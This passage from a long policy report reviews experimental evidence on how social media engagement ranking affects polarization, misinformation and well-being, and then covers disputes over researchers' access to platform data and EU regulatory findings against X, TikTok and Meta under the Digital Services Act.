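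In 2024 Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook hadn't used its normal ranking throughout the experiment. Around the election it had made emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, the temporary measures behind the "nicer news feed" that some employees wanted to keep. As a result, the comparison group saw less misinformation than Facebook users normally would. Readers of the original paper could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

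Guess and colleagues stood by their results. They replied that they had measured the algorithm as it ran at the time and had warned in their paper that the findings might not hold in other periods. The journal *Science* published an editorial about the dispute but didn't correct the paper.

The criticism mainly affects the finding about untrustworthy sources. The critics didn't show that the emergency changes altered anyone's political attitudes, and the experiment had been running for more than a month by election day. Still, the polarization result also relies on a comparison with an unusually benign version of Facebook.

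### Moving hostile posts

Other researchers have changed particular kinds of posts instead of reordering the whole feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this without X's cooperation. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed, and a language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of people's feeds.

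The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. For a week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed. Before and after, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers equate this to roughly three years of growth in American partisan hostility. This comparison makes the change sound larger than it would feel, because someone who moves from 30 degrees to 32 still dislikes the other party. The final version of the study appeared in *Science* in 2025.

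The experiment also briefly affected mood. When surveyed within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. A survey at the end of the week found no significant difference in their emotions.

About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so their expectations are less likely to have influenced their answers, the problem Meta said had undermined Project Mercury. The 2024 version of the paper also reported no significant change in visits, likes, reposts or time on X. If that result holds in larger tests, a platform could show less hostile content at little commercial cost.

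Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This complicates the usual account of engagement ranking, because such ranking could increase hostility just by showing people more politics.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test of five alternatives to the platforms' rankings, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest people in both parties.

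Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Well-being didn't change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used the apps on their phones got only part of the treatment. The researchers think a platform could achieve more, partly because the people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking.

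Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test that compared an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological feed with a third that pushed down toxic posts and very frequent posters and favored constructive dialogue. People with the third feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the 2020 studies, people who had used a ranked feed for years switched to a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the switch in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among those people, the algorithm made a difference:

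| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Expressed negative views of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

For every 100 people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, about six more ended up thinking the investigations were unacceptable. People who made the reverse switch showed no comparable opposite change, although that group was three times as large.

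The likely explanation is that the algorithm had introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept following after it was turned off. The chronological feed continued to show them those accounts. The 2020 experiments may have found no effect partly because turning off an algorithm after years of use doesn't undo its influence on whom people follow.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. X could do that for reasons other than engagement, including its owner's preferences, so the results don't show that ranking by engagement caused the shift. Most users accepted the default feed, and those who had chosen the chronological one may also react differently. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect polarization or well-being.

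### Paying people to quit

Studies of people leaving a platform altogether have produced clearer evidence about mood. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked Facebook users how much money they would want in exchange for giving it up for four weeks. From the 61% who asked for less than $102, they randomly chose a group and paid them to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 US midterm elections.

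The people who quit Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it watching television alone and some seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their views on political issues became less polarized. They also reported being somewhat happier and less depressed and anxious. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a quarter less than the comparison group. They asked for less money to give it up again, which suggests that some of them had overestimated how much they would miss it.

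Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' 2025 study was much larger, with almost 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users before the 2020 election. One group quit for six weeks, while the comparison group quit for only the first week. Researchers measure such effects in standard deviations, which are based on how much people normally differ. The last column below converts the effects to ranks by showing where someone who started in the middle of 100 people, ordered from least to most content, would end up.

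| Experiment | Improvement in standard deviations | New rank out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 | 54th |
| Facebook, 2020 | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Instagram, 2020 | 0.04 | 52nd |

These are small gains. The 2020 team put the 2018 effect at 25–40% of the typical benefit of psychological treatments such as therapy, which makes it sound more useful, though not everyone benefits much from therapy. All the quitters knew they had quit, so the results have the same weakness that Meta cited when it ended Project Mercury. The reduction in polarization didn't recur among people who quit before the 2020 election, when the effects on polarization were close to zero.

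*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimated how much people's use of social media exceeds what they want. The researchers offered people temporary payments to use their phones less and, separately, a tool for limiting their own screen time. Many people chose to set limits, and use stayed lower after the payments ended. The researchers combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. At that rate, someone who spends 60 minutes a day on social media would want to spend only about 41. The exact share depends on the model, but the estimate draws on people who acted on their stated wishes by limiting their own use.

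### Wishing a platform away

Someone who quits a platform alone misses what their friends are still sharing there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tried to separate this loss from the value of the platform itself. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake.

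TikTok users wanted $59 on average to leave the platform if everyone else stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. When asked about a deal in which other students at their university would leave too, TikTok users were willing to pay $28 on average for everyone, including themselves, to leave, and Instagram users were willing to pay $10.

The second answer suggests that many users wished TikTok didn't exist and used it largely because others did. An economist who asked only the first question would miss this and conclude that the app was worth $59 a month to each of its users. A company that tracks visits would make a similar mistake, because the engagement of these reluctant users would look the same as that of students who loved the app.

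The students were only imagining a campus without TikTok, and participants in the 2018 experiment had misjudged how much they would miss Facebook. Even so, the result suggests that experiments in which individuals quit may underestimate the benefit of everyone quitting together.

Facebook's early rollout provides a rough test of what happens when whole networks join. The company opened to colleges one group at a time from 2004, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations, close to the size of the improvement when people quit in 2018. The researchers suspect the cause was students comparing themselves with others. Facebook didn't launch its News Feed until September 2006, so engagement ranking can't have been the main cause.

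### How much weight small averages can bear

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that engagement ranking does the average adult little or no harm. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found that changing the feed affected well-being, and Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Quitting the platform helps a little, but people who quit give up much more than the ranked feed. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* suggests that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarization. In *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) interprets the 2020 results as showing the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization.

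This is a strong case against the claim that ranking is making most adults miserable. None of these experiments has shown that engagement ranking itself, rather than social media use in general, lowers people's lasting well-being.

This is weaker evidence against the claim that ranking gives people things they don't want, which the Twitter audit tested more directly. The experiments also disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Party loyalties form over decades, so a few weeks with another feed may barely affect them, while a hostile post can make someone angry immediately. Piccardi and colleagues found that people's anger changed while they were using the feed, but that the same people showed no lasting change in emotion.

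Like the companies' A/B tests, these experiments miss any harm that reaches both groups equally. A political party that has learned to post attacks will keep posting them, and volunteers with a chronological feed will see some of them too.

An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better after quitting Facebook, or that one person in 20 improved by 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move from the 50th percentile to about the 88th, while the rest didn't change. Allcott and colleagues' 2025 study found signs that the gains from quitting Instagram were concentrated among women under 25, and those from quitting Facebook among people over 35. These findings were exploratory, which makes them more likely to be due to chance. The experiments recruited adults and college students, so they provide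 little evidence about the younger teenagers at the center of the lawsuits.

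## Disputes over researchers' access to platform data

The teams that experimented on real users got their data either from volunteers' browsers or from Meta, with its consent. Neither arrangement gives outsiders all the data that a company's own data scientists can look up at any time.

### What outsiders can't collect

To judge a feed, researchers need a record of what it showed each person, including the posts that person scrolled past. Suppose two posts each have 1,000 likes, but the feed showed one to 10,000 people and the other to a million. A researcher who can count only likes can't tell that the second post got a hundred times as much exposure.

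Researchers also need the predictions and ranking scores used to place each post. Without them, it is hard to tell which feature of a post moved it up the feed.

The third gap is the results of internal A/B tests, since a company may already have run the experiment that outsiders are struggling to imitate. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Twitter staff and academics compared feeds using about two million users whom the company had randomly given a chronological feed, whereas the independent Twitter audit of 2023 had 806 participants. Researchers asked for A/B test data when the EU was drawing up its access rules, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

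Without these records, outsiders rely on other sources. Some use an API, an interface that lets programs request data in bulk. Others run software that copies what a website displays, known as scraping, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension. A few get datasets that the company has prepared. Platforms have restricted or mishandled all of these sources.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

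In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University released a browser extension called Ad Observer. Thousands of volunteers installed it. It copied the advertisements that Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation for each one, and the team put the results in a public database, the Ad Observatory. Facebook's own archive of political advertisements included little information about targeting. The team also found political advertisements that Facebook had failed to label.

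Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. This also cut them off from the advertising archive's API and from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool they were using to study misinformation.

Facebook's stated reason was privacy. It said the extension collected information about people who hadn't installed it, and it cited its obligations under a 2019 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher, had made a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends at the time, so Kogan got data on as many as 87 million people. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Under the order, Facebook paid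 a $5 billion penalty and promised to supervise outsiders' access more closely.

The NYU team replied that the people who hadn't consented were advertisers, whose names appear on advertisements they paid to publish. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect friends' posts. Two days after Facebook disabled the accounts, an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

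Facebook's concern had some basis, because an extension can potentially read everything on a page and the next team might be less careful. But a code review like Mozilla's would have dealt with that risk without ending the research.

### A dataset with half the users missing

Facebook also offered academics data on its own terms. In 2018 it agreed to work with Social Science One, a group of academics, on a dataset about links that people shared on Facebook. Researchers got the main release almost two years later. It contained estimates of how many people had viewed, clicked on or shared each link, with random noise added to protect individuals. For Americans, it also broke the numbers down by estimated political leaning.

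In August 2021 Facebook published a report on its most widely viewed posts. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared it with the dataset Facebook had given academics and found that the numbers didn't match. Facebook then admitted that the dataset had left out about half of its American users, those who hadn't engaged with enough political pages for the company to estimate their leanings. It apologized and blamed a technical error.

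This was worse than losing a random half of users. If people with clear political leanings got 10% of their links from political sites and everyone else got 2%, the true average would be 6%, but the dataset would show 10%. A larger sample of the same users would give the same wrong answer. Nothing suggests that Facebook did this on purpose. Researchers had worked with the data for more than a year before they had another set of Facebook figures to check it against.

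### The end of free access at Twitter and CrowdTangle

From 2021 Twitter let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free, which is one reason so much research on social media is about Twitter. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access. Musk said that scammers and "opinion manipulators" were abusing the free API to run bots, and that a charge of about $100 a month with an identity check would largely stop them.

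That explanation fits anonymous developers better than academics, who already had to describe their institution and project when they applied. The $100 package was also much too small to replace what academics had lost, and large-scale access reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were getting the most reactions, comments and shares. A New York Times reporter used it to publish daily lists of the top links on Facebook, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Meta objected that the lists measured engagement and that few people might have seen those posts. The objection is fair, because two posts with 1,000 likes each can have reached very different numbers of people.

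The replacement, the Meta Content Library, does include view counts. But Meta limits it to approved academics and nonprofit researchers, so most newsrooms lost access, and those who are approved have to work inside a controlled system. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes a growing gap since these closures between the demand for independent evidence and the data researchers can get. Her example of the demand is Meta's settlement with the US states, because someone will have to find out whether the new limits on teenagers' use work.

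Twitter's academic program is a counterexample to the claim in Tech Policy Press' *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that "No platform has ever volunteered this access." But the program's sudden end supports the article's main argument that researchers can't depend on a company's goodwill.

### X's lawsuit and American law on scraping

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that tested TikTok with accounts registered as 13-year-olds, also published reports in 2023 saying that Twitter (now X) was leaving hateful posts up. X sued that July, accusing the group of breaking X's terms of service by scraping tweets and of using someone else's login to get data from Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required showing that the reports were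 false.

In March 2024 Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case. He wrote, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X appealed.

One of the two main legal risks for researchers who scrape websites in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking that forbids accessing a computer without authorization. Companies had argued that anyone who breaks a website's terms lacks authorization. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, and a judge ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not be a crime under the act. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court found that scraping pages anyone can see without logging in probably doesn't violate the act either.

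Platforms can also sue for breach of contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts the platform's terms, which usually ban scraping and fake accounts. HiQ, which scraped LinkedIn profiles to sell analysis to employers, did well on the hacking claim but lost on the contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't forbid a company from scraping while logged out.

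That decision helps researchers who want public posts much more than those studying personalized feeds, which many platforms show only to people who log in. A researcher who runs test accounts on such a platform probably breaks its terms, even if the work isn't a crime. Most companies don't sue over this, but a small organization might drop a project because it couldn't afford to defend a lawsuit, even one it would win.

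### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to some data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, which enforces those rules, extended them to Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

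Article 40 creates separate routes to public and non-public data:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | August 2023 | October 2025 |
| What it covers | Whatever people can see on the platform, such as posts and like counts | Internal records, potentially including exposure data and A/B tests |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | Researchers affiliated with a research institution |
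| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |

On either route, researchers must disclose their funding and show that they can protect personal data. They can request only data that is necessary and proportionate for studying "systemic risks" in the EU (European Commission, 2025). These risks include harm to elections, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of whether engagement ranking makes users feel worse should qualify.

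Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They can apply in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If the coordinator approves the application, the applicant becomes a "vetted researcher" and the coordinator sends the platform a formal order for the data, known as a reasoned request.

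The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing access would create serious risks for the security of its service or for confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request. Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within a short deadline. The procedure also allows for mediation.

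### The fine on X

The first company to be punished under the DSA was X. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing access to public data. (The rest concerned X's advertising archive and its blue check marks.)

In the first five months of the rule, X had no defined process for handling applications and approved none, according to the decision as reported in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). X later assigned three part-time employees to the work. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It often asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

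The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) sets out X's defense. X argued that researchers could have bought access or written to a general email address during the early months, and that paying for data is normal in research. It said it had rejected researchers outside the EU partly to avoid sending personal data abroad. X also read the law as covering only research that directly and exclusively concerns risks in the EU, and said this caution helped prevent misuse.

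The Commission rejected most of this. It decided that access to public data must be free, that applicants need not live in the EU, and that a study of elections around the world can qualify if it helps explain risks within the EU. It also ruled that X can't use its terms of service to ban eligible researchers from scraping public data.

X had a better argument about some of the evidence. It complained that the Commission had chosen to study rejections that looked especially flawed, and that a critical survey relied on researchers who chose to report their experiences. A low acceptance rate could also mean that many applications were poor. But X's internal documents showed that it had no process at first, which the quality of later applications can't explain.

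X has also disputed how the Commission handled the evidence, and Brandstätter and Hirst expected that argument to reach the EU's courts (*Text of EU's X decision sheds light on 'rigid' evidence rules*, 2026). In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's compliance plan, which promised free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because the arrangements for auditing it were weak (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, so the results won't be known before January 2027.

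The Commission had reached similar preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025, saying their procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides. Meta denied breaking the Digital Services Act. TikTok said easing its safeguards would conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and asked regulators to explain how to follow both laws.

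### Going to court before an election

Enforcement by the Commission is too slow for someone studying an election next month. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit in Berlin, therefore went to court itself, suing X in February 2025. It wanted public data, such as posts' reach, likes and shares, to study Germany's approaching federal election.

Less than 72 hours after DRI sued, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide access, as Euronews (2025) reported. X didn't have to hand over anything, because the court lifted the order after a hearing in May, three months after the election. According to heise online's *Data access for researchers*, it did so because the case wasn't urgent enough for emergency proceedings, although it accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA.

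DRI had more success before Hungary's 2026 election. In February 2026, Berlin's Court of Appeal ordered X to give DRI free use of its API without quotas until the end of June (*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, by Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026)). DRI's lawyers call the ruling a landmark. It shows that a national court may enforce the right to public data at a researcher's request, but the EU's own courts haven't settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA in this way.

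### Half of what people saw on Instagram

Researchers who get approval may still receive incomplete data. Luka Bekavac and his colleagues tested this during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok and saved every post the apps sent to those accounts. They then requested the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research tools.

Meta's tool includes posts only from accounts with a minimum number of followers. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that this rule alone excluded 49.35% of the posts shown to the test accounts in Instagram's Explore section.

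A researcher who used only Meta's tool to study whether Explore helps unknown accounts spread political rumors would find rumors only from accounts with a substantial following, because Meta had removed small accounts from the data. She might conclude that a few well-known people are responsible and that Instagram's software rarely recommends unknown accounts, even though her data could not have shown otherwise. Bekavac's team noticed the gap only because it had collected its own copy of the feeds.

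Other omissions affect research on ranking more directly. Instagram sends a web browser 236 pieces of information about a single post, while the research tool provides 100. On TikTok the figures are 186 and 32. Many of the missing items concern the platform's decisions, such as labels showing that it had lowered a post's ranking. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

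As a result, approved researchers can learn a lot about what users post but much less about how the software treats those posts. The DSA doesn't define public data, and Meta has changed its own definition three times since it launched the tool. X's promise to supply "appropriate volumes" of data doesn't settle what counts as public either. Bekavac and Palmieri want the law to count as public everything a platform recommends to users and all the information it sends to their devices.

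### The first year of vetted access

Researchers would need non-public data to compare ranking scores or read A/B tests. They have been able to apply for it since late October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns recorded that regulators still hadn't approved any by mid-September, so no study published by then could have used vetted access.

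In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application, one of the early ones to be rejected. They applied on the first day for TikTok data to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public data that was hard to get through TikTok's API, and internal data that included user reports and the company's enforcement guidelines.

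The Irish regulator refused the application almost four months later because it failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, the team hadn't justified the data and time periods in enough detail or shown sufficient independence from commercial interests. Its members worked full time at two Dutch universities, but the team failed to prove its status as a research team because the documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.

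Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared their data access application like a grant application, but the process is a legal procedure in which the regulator's decision can end up in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible but favors large universities. According to Bruns, a study comparing several platforms also needs a separate application for each one.

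The platforms haven't caused this particular delay, because a regulator has to approve an application before it can order a company to provide data. The delay also means that nobody yet knows how often companies will object on grounds of trade secrets, or whether regulators will accept those objections. The system may speed up once the first cases set a pattern.

Researchers in Britain have similar complaints. After a year's work, a taskforce led by Katharine Dommett and Amy Orben found that researchers there still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). British academics can also use Article 40 if their research concerns risks in the EU, because it doesn't require applicants to live there.

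### American visa bans

In the United States, some politicians call this kind of research a step towards censorship. In January 2026, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision against X, calling it a secret censorship decision. Marsh and Seiling point out that the Commission was going to publish a version anyway, and that the decision's section on researchers concerns data anyone could buy from X for $5,000 a month.

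In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressuring American platforms to suppress opinions. One was Thierry Breton, who had been the EU commissioner in charge of the DSA. The other four run organizations that report on online content or help people harmed by it. They are Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the head of the Global Disinformation Index, and two leaders of the German group HateAid.

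Ahmed is British but lives legally in the United States with his family, so he risked deportation. He sued, and on December 25 a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or removing him.

The government's argument against Breton is easier to understand, because he had helped enforce a law that can cost a company 6% of its worldwide revenue. Ahmed's organization has no such power, though it does campaign for companies to take down more content, which some people reasonably see as a threat to free speech. But if publishing critical reports is enough to lose a visa, foreign academics at American universities have reason to avoid the subject. They could be deterred even if Ahmed wins his case.

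### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

Kogan was a university researcher, so companies have reason to worry that academics will misuse data. X also argued that public posts can be sensitive, for example if users later deleted them or if someone analyzes a very large number of them together. A record of everything a person has seen could be even more revealing, since it might suggest an illness they have never mentioned online.

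The usual reply is that platforms sell the same data. Bekavac and Palmieri say that X's confidentiality argument fails because paying customers could already get equivalent access. This convincingly answers X, which had less reason to trust an anonymous customer than a university, but it doesn't show that the data is harmless or help someone who wants a deleted post to disappear. Researchers who discard deleted posts respect that wish but lose many of the rule-breaking posts they most need to study. Letting them analyze such posts on a secure system, without taking copies, would reduce the conflict.

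Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold A/B test results. These are averages over thousands or millions of people, so a company can release them without identifying anyone, as Facebook could have done with the drop in sessions from its "bad for the world" experiment.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Test results can show competitors what a company plans to launch, and exact ranking weights can help spammers. But both lose value over time, so delaying publication by a year or two would protect most of what matters commercially. Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023, which suggests that companies can reveal a lot about a ranking system without ruining it.

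Companies also worry that researchers will publish only alarming results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate is open about wanting platforms to change, and its TikTok report overstated how much harmful material it found. Letting other researchers check the work can prevent this, but restricting data to a few approved teams wouldn't. For example, Efstratiou's group used data shared from the 2023 Twitter audit to test other explanations for the apparent advantage of right-leaning accounts.

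Vetted access makes that kind of checking difficult. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect the contracts to forbid researchers from sharing the data outside their team. Anyone who doubted a finding would then have to submit a new application, and the first applications have already taken months.

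## What regulators and appointed auditors can see

The European Commission can already demand internal data from the largest platforms, while academics are still waiting for vetted access. It has used that power to challenge how TikTok, Instagram and Facebook hold people's attention. In the United States, Meta agreed in its August 2026 settlement with the states to let an auditor examine its systems. Regulators and auditors can get records that no test account or volunteer's browser would capture, but most of them check whether a company followed a rule rather than whether its users are better off.

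### From risk report to final decision

The DSA makes platforms examine themselves first, and the Commission steps in later:

1. At least once a year, the platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, including how its recommender system contributes to them.
2. The platform takes measures to reduce those risks. The measures have to be reasonable, proportionate and effective.
3. An outside firm audits the platform's compliance every year. The platform chooses the firm and pays for the audit. Unless the result is fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will change, or why it won't.
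4. The Commission can request information, inspect the company's premises and require explanations of its algorithms.
5. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and then send the company preliminary findings. The company can examine the evidence and reply.
6. The Commission either accepts binding commitments from the company or decides whether it broke the law. A breach can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

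The cases about engagement-driven design have all reached step five, the preliminary finding, which is more like a prosecutor's charge than a verdict. The next step could take a long time because DSA proceedings have no fixed deadlines. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission says it wants TikTok to fix the problem rather than pay a fine.

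### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess this risk properly and failing to reduce it.

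Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported officials as saying that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators looked at material such as "what I eat in a day" videos, which can seem harmless one at a time but, according to the officials, do damage through repetition. They deliberately left out videos that were illegal or against TikTok's rules. This keeps the case about ranking, because TikTok can't answer it by deleting banned videos faster.

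The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It also tested the service, and one official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which fits the experience of academics who run test accounts. The Commission is sensibly keeping its methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this means outsiders can't judge whether the tests resembled real viewing. TikTok had objected that the Wall Street Journal's tests with bots did not.

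TikTok already uses what it calls dispersion to break up sequences of similar videos. The Commission says dispersion doesn't work well enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "Not Interested" button stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments support the last point only partly, because the unwanted subject came back in 5 of 15 runs, and only after an account had started watching it again. The Commission says the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something, which would account for those five cases.

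The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Dropping viewing time would be the most drastic change. TikTok's users actively engage with only a little over 5% of recommended videos, so after 200 videos the system would have responses to about ten of them instead of 200 viewing times. It would take longer to detect that a user lingers on sad videos or that she enjoys cooking. A user who pressed like on every sad video could still fill her feed with them.

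TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The company can now examine the file and reply in writing.

### How TikTok rated its own risk

TikTok had acknowledged much of the problem before the Commission did. In its 2025 risk report, it accepted that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm people's well-being even when every video follows the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that TikTok then failed to measure that risk. TikTok gave one rating to a broad category that also covers extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. The rating was medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after, and readers can't tell how much of either rating comes from rabbit holes.

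The evidence for the lower rating is weaker still. TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. Suppose 40 of the next 100 videos in a girl's feed are about dieting, and none breaks a rule. The removal figures stay the same whether dispersion cuts the 40 to 10 or does nothing. Isola also criticizes TikTok for measuring its safety tools by how many people adopt them instead of what effect they have.

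Such claims can be checked against documents from American lawsuits. Kentucky's failed redactions revealed that, in TikTok's own test, its screen-time tool cut teenagers' use by only a minute and a half a day. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has compared the EU risk reports of Meta and TikTok with material from US litigation, and stresses that few teenagers tend to use the safety tools meant for them when those tools are optional.

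TikTok may also have had much better evidence about dispersion than it offered. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10% of users who didn't receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022. He had been watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death can't show whether the changes would have protected him, but comparing the whole group with other users should show how far the changes reduced such streams. A regulator with the power to demand internal data could ask for that comparison.

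### Addictive design at Instagram and Facebook

The European Commission issued its preliminary finding against Meta on July 10, 2026, a little over two years after opening proceedings. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations together, so the case is less directly about ranking than the one against TikTok's feed. The Commission was still investigating rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook separately.

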